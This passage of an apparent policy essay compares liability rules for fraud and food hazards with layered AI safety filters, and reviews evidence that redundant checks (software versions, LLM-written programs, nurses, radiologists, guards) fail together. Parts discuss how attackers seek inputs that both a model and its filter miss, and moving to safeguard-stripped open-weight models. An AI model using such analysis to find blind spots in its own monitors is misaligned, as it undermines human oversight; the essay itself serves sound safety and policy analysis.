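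In January 2018 the FDA announced that it did not intend to enforce the assurance requirement while reconsidering it (*Policy Regarding Certain Entities Subject to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice*). Manufacturers still had to disclose the hazard, according to National Law Review. The assurance requirement was still in the regulations in February 2026.

The FDA never fully implemented the assurances, so this history can't show whether they would have prevented illness. National counts of food poisoning can't isolate the effect of the disclosures either, because American laboratories adopted genetic sequencing of bacteria over the same period. Sequencing helps them link cases they would once have missed, so recorded outbreaks could rise even if food became safer.

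### Comparing the rules with AI filters

| | Counterfeit cards | Transfer scams | Food hazards | AI filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can investigators identify the failed layer? | Yes, from the payment record | Sometimes, but the equal split doesn't require it | Often, from laboratory tests and processing records | Only with good records from each layer |
| Is there a standard for adequate checking? | Yes: chip or no chip | None that changes the shares | Yes, for many processes, such as heating | No general one |
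| Can people measure the loss in money? | Yes | Yes, apart from distress | Partly; illness is harder to value | For fraud, fairly easily; for injuries, with difficulty |
| Does an adversary adapt? | Yes | Yes | Rarely; bacteria don't look for the weaker company | Attackers do; accidents don't |

The card rule works because a shop either has a working chip terminal or doesn't, and the chip is very good at stopping copied cards. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI that makes a deployer pay if it has no filter. That rule would be easy to apply, but the homework firm could comply by switching on a filter that misses everything the model misses. The rule would need a test of how much protection the filter adds to a particular model, and no such test is generally accepted.

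The British split suits AI better because nobody has to work out which layer failed. Its unfairness tends to even out across many claims. A bank that pays too much in one case may pay too little in another, and British firms handled more than 300,000 eligible claims in 18 months. But the homework firm may only ever have one serious accident, so wrongly paying half of $300,000 could ruin it. Equal shares would be easier to defend for frequent, modest losses, such as when customers are tricked into sending money through a bank's AI assistant. For a rare and severe injury, the companies should at least be able to show that one of them was much more careless.

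Paying the victim before the firms settle their shares would be useful in either case. Paying within five days would be harder when the victim is an injured child, because her future medical costs may take months to estimate. An insurer could still pay the early bills while the developer and deployer argued about the rest.

The food rule's form of disclosure would be useful for AI and easy to adopt. A developer could label a model "not tested with children", just as the pepper company labels its product as untreated. Collecting annual promises from thousands of small customers would probably create the same paperwork that troubled the FDA, so a developer could ask for them only from firms making children's products or other risky applications.

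However, the pepper company knows about salmonella and that boiling kills it, while the developer in the kitchen accident didn't know about the weakness. With a label about missing tests, the homework firm would have known where to look, but the label would not have given it a way to make the answers safe. The developer should be able to pass a hazard on only if the deployer has a control that works, such as blocking a risky function entirely.

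Attackers adapt, which makes any of these rules harder to judge. American card fraud moved to online shops, and some British scams probably moved to foreign accounts. If a rule covered only rented models, people seeking dangerous instructions could switch to open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A regulator would have to count harm from both kinds of model to know whether the rule had prevented attacks or only moved them. Children asking about chemistry homework won't switch models to avoid a filter, so a fall in their injuries would be easier to interpret.

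## Medicine, software and security, where the effect of a second check has been studied

The British fraud figures don't show how much protection one firm's checks added to the other's. Researchers have studied second checks more directly in programming, hospitals and breast screening. A second check may add little because it misses the same cases as the first, or because people take less care when they know somebody else is checking. The evidence on shared misses is much stronger than that on carelessness.

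### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working alone from the same specification, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set wouldn't remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared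 the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

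Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one point is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared at both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They blamed the faults on casual student programming, a small task and inadequate testing, and argued that a stricter process would have removed most of them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added that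 a later UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Counting identical faults can miss shared failures, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. A filter supplier therefore can't prove that its product fails independently of the model by showing that the two work differently.

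The strongest answer to the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson even though one of the critics took part. The objection about size is fair, since Knight and Leveson's programs had only a few hundred lines, and they limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. They also didn't call extra versions useless, and in their data, majority voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 to 40 per million.

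AI systems make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents from several suppliers, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the expected 115. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of the pairs written with the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems lowered this only to 55%.

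Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few very bad programs. Nearly a third of the trios still failed, about 416 times each on average, because a majority of their members shared a mistake. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. A deployer that buys its guard model from a different company than its main model can therefore expect some extra protection, but much less than multiplying the two models' miss rates would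 suggest.

### Why some cases defeat every checker

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain these results with a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised in 1985. Each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a newly written program will fail on it. Two teams may work entirely separately, so that their programs fail independently on any particular input, and the programs will still tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. The chance that both fail on a random input is:

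(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs, here labelled A to E.

| Input | How often it occurs | Chance that one program fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 0.4% | 60% | 36% |
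| D | 0.45% | 70% | 49% |
| E | 0.05% | 30% | 9% |
| Average | | 0.58% | 0.37% |

Squaring the average failure rate of 0.58% predicts a joint failure rate of 0.0034%, but the actual rate is about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the input is probably C or D, so the other program has a 64% chance of failing too. The same effect accounted for much of the overlap among the safeguards around Vicuna.

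The solution is to build checks that tend to miss different things. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, show that software versions developed by different methods can in theory do better than versions that fail independently. For example, suppose half of all dangerous requests to the homework helper are blunt and half sound innocent. The model misses 2% of the blunt ones and 18% of the innocent-sounding ones, while the filter misses 36% and 4%. Their overall miss rates are 10% and 20%, as in the earlier example. If they fail independently within each group, only 0.7% of dangerous requests get past both, compared with 2% for layers that fail independently overall. The homework firm would do better with this filter than with one that caught more dangerous requests overall but tended to miss the same ones as the model.

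To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, a limit of one failure in a million requires about 4.6 million tests. Multiplying two separately measured failure rates takes fewer tests, but it assumes that the failures are independent, which engineers would also have to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption when the required failure rates are extremely low.

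### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals some of the answer, perhaps by asking, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required independent checks for 3,563 of them and described the procedure step by step. Nurses double-checked 94% of these doses, but checked only 36 (1%) independently. The observers' records, compared with the patients' charts, showed 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. These counts include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4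 minutes each, which would cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year.

The nurses hardly ever did independent checks, so these results provide almost no evidence about them. Primed checks could still have a benefit, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher after adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards. Where double-checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for those they didn't. Nearly all these checks were primed too. The nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help, or they may have chosen doses less prone to error.

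*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that appeared in print in 2020, found 13 relevant studies but rated only three as good. Two of those compared error rates or error detection:

- In a Finnish hospital, double-checked doses had 56% lower odds of an error. The study was observational, so other differences between the doses may have contributed.
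- In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the pairs told to double-check noticed a planted dosing error, compared with 9% of the others. The groups handled different drugs, and a gap of this size could be chance in such a small trial.

An older randomised trial found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. Its researchers doubted that the difference mattered in practice, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*.

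Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* overstates their review by citing it as evidence that double-checking doesn't work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* and still recommends independent checks for selected medicines. That policy is reasonable for the most dangerous drugs, but it rests more on the reasoning behind independent checks than on measured results.

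*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because they were interrupted or short of time, the medicine room was crowded, or no colleague was free. In a simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff typically carried out one of the seven steps in a double check.

### Do people take less care?

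Zhao and colleagues suggest that double-checking may shift responsibility between nurses and make each less attentive. The hospital studies can't confirm this because they mostly counted the errors that remained after both nurses had finished. An unchanged error rate could mean that the second nurse caught nothing, or that the second nurse's catches offset extra mistakes by the first.

A laboratory experiment by Dietlind Cymek and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring attention. The 42 participants looked for faults in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. Late in the task, the robot missed five faults. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, while those following the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time and examined about as much of each board, so a supervisor would have seen no difference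 in effort.

This is evidence about the person who checks second, after watching the first checker do well. It is relevant to a deployer that stops testing its filter because the developer's model has behaved well for months. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer relaxes because its customers have filters. The experiment was also small, and nobody's health or money depended on the result.

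### Two readers of the same mammogram

Breast screening provides better measurements because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. Taylor and Potts combined the earlier studies in 2008 and found that when a third reader or a discussion settled disagreements, double reading raised the odds of finding a cancer by about 8% and lowered the odds of recalling a woman for more tests by about 6%.

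The rule for settling disagreements largely determines how many false alarms two checks produce. Suppose each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, independently of the other. If either reader can order a recall, 9.75% of healthy women come back for tests they don't need. If a third reader decides the disputed cases, the figure can fall below 5%. Most AI products use the first rule, blocking a request if either the model or the filter objects. The homework firm could instead send disputed answers to a larger guard model, which would add a short delay.

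In a Swedish trial, Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from 55,581 women. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, while one radiologist and the AI found 261 and recalled about 4% fewer women. The difference in cancers is small, but it suggests that a second reader of a different kind can be at least as useful as one of the same kind.

The larger MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard double reading or to a system in which AI scored the images. With AI, one radiologist read most images and two read those with the highest scores. This found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. The false alarm rate was 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Results published in 2026 covered cancers that appeared between screenings, some of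 which the readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that the AI system was no worse. Reading most images once and the riskiest twice was therefore more efficient than reading them all twice. A deployer could likewise run its most expensive filter only on questions about chemicals, medicines or self-harm.

### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

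In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three arguments that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure.

Adding a guard can make security worse, because the new guard may be a traitor. Suppose an outside attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each guard, and each guard has a 0.1% chance of being a traitor who can let the attacker in. The attacker succeeds about 20% of the time against one guard and about 0.5% of the time against five. A sixth guard raises that to about 0.6%, because the added risk of a traitor outweighs the extra protection. Such betrayals do happen, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. An added AI layer can also create a new risk, for instance if an outside filtering company stores children's conversations and somebody steals them.

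**Shirking.** Guards may watch less closely if they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder.

Managers may take more risks when they have a second safeguard, which offsets the safety it adds. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA had accepted damage to seals in the booster rockets partly because each joint had a second seal. A firm offering an AI homework tool might similarly lower its minimum age from ten to six after adding a safety filter.

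The evidence for these three effects is uneven. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's show that backups share failures, but not that adding one makes a system worse overall. The evidence for shirking comes from some laboratory work and from the economic models of firms that rely on each other. The evidence that people take more risks comes mostly from individual accidents, where it is hard to know what they would have done without the backup. Nobody has published a comparison of thefts or break-ins at nuclear sites before and after they added guards, and these events are probably too rare for a comparison to be possible. Sagan's argument is a good reason to look for these effects, but a court can't use it to estimate how often they occur.

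### What applies to a developer and a deployer

The software results apply most directly to AI models and safety filters, because both are software and their builders often use similar data. If a developer and a deployer tell a court that their layers were independent, the court should ask for a test of both layers together.

A guard model can be given context without being primed. It often does better when it reads the user's question along with the answer, as Anthropic's classifiers did. The question is evidence, as a patient's chart is for the second nurse. A deployer should give its filter such evidence but not the main model's judgment that the answer is safe, because the filter could simply repeat that judgment.

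The people who choose a filter's settings, pay for its tests and read its logs might put in less effort because another layer exists. Studies of nurses and inspectors are therefore relevant to the staff at both companies, but not to how the filter classifies each answer, which doesn't change just because there is another layer.

Two nurses on a ward also share an employer, which can train them together, watch them work and change the procedure for both. A developer and a deployer have separate budgets, and neither can usually inspect the other's work, which makes shirking easier to hide. Because their budgets are separate, each company may also have to pay separately for an injury, whereas a nurse rarely pays for a colleague's mistake.

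The biggest difference from checking for tumours or dosing errors is that attackers look for cases that both checkers will miss. In the example with five inputs, both programs fail on 0.37% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker who has discovered input D has a 49% chance of beating a newly written pair of programs with it. If a particular pair fails on D, the attack will work on that pair every time. A joint test on ordinary traffic would suit cases like the girl's innocent chemistry question, but a bank facing fraudsters also needs testers who search for its equivalent of input D.
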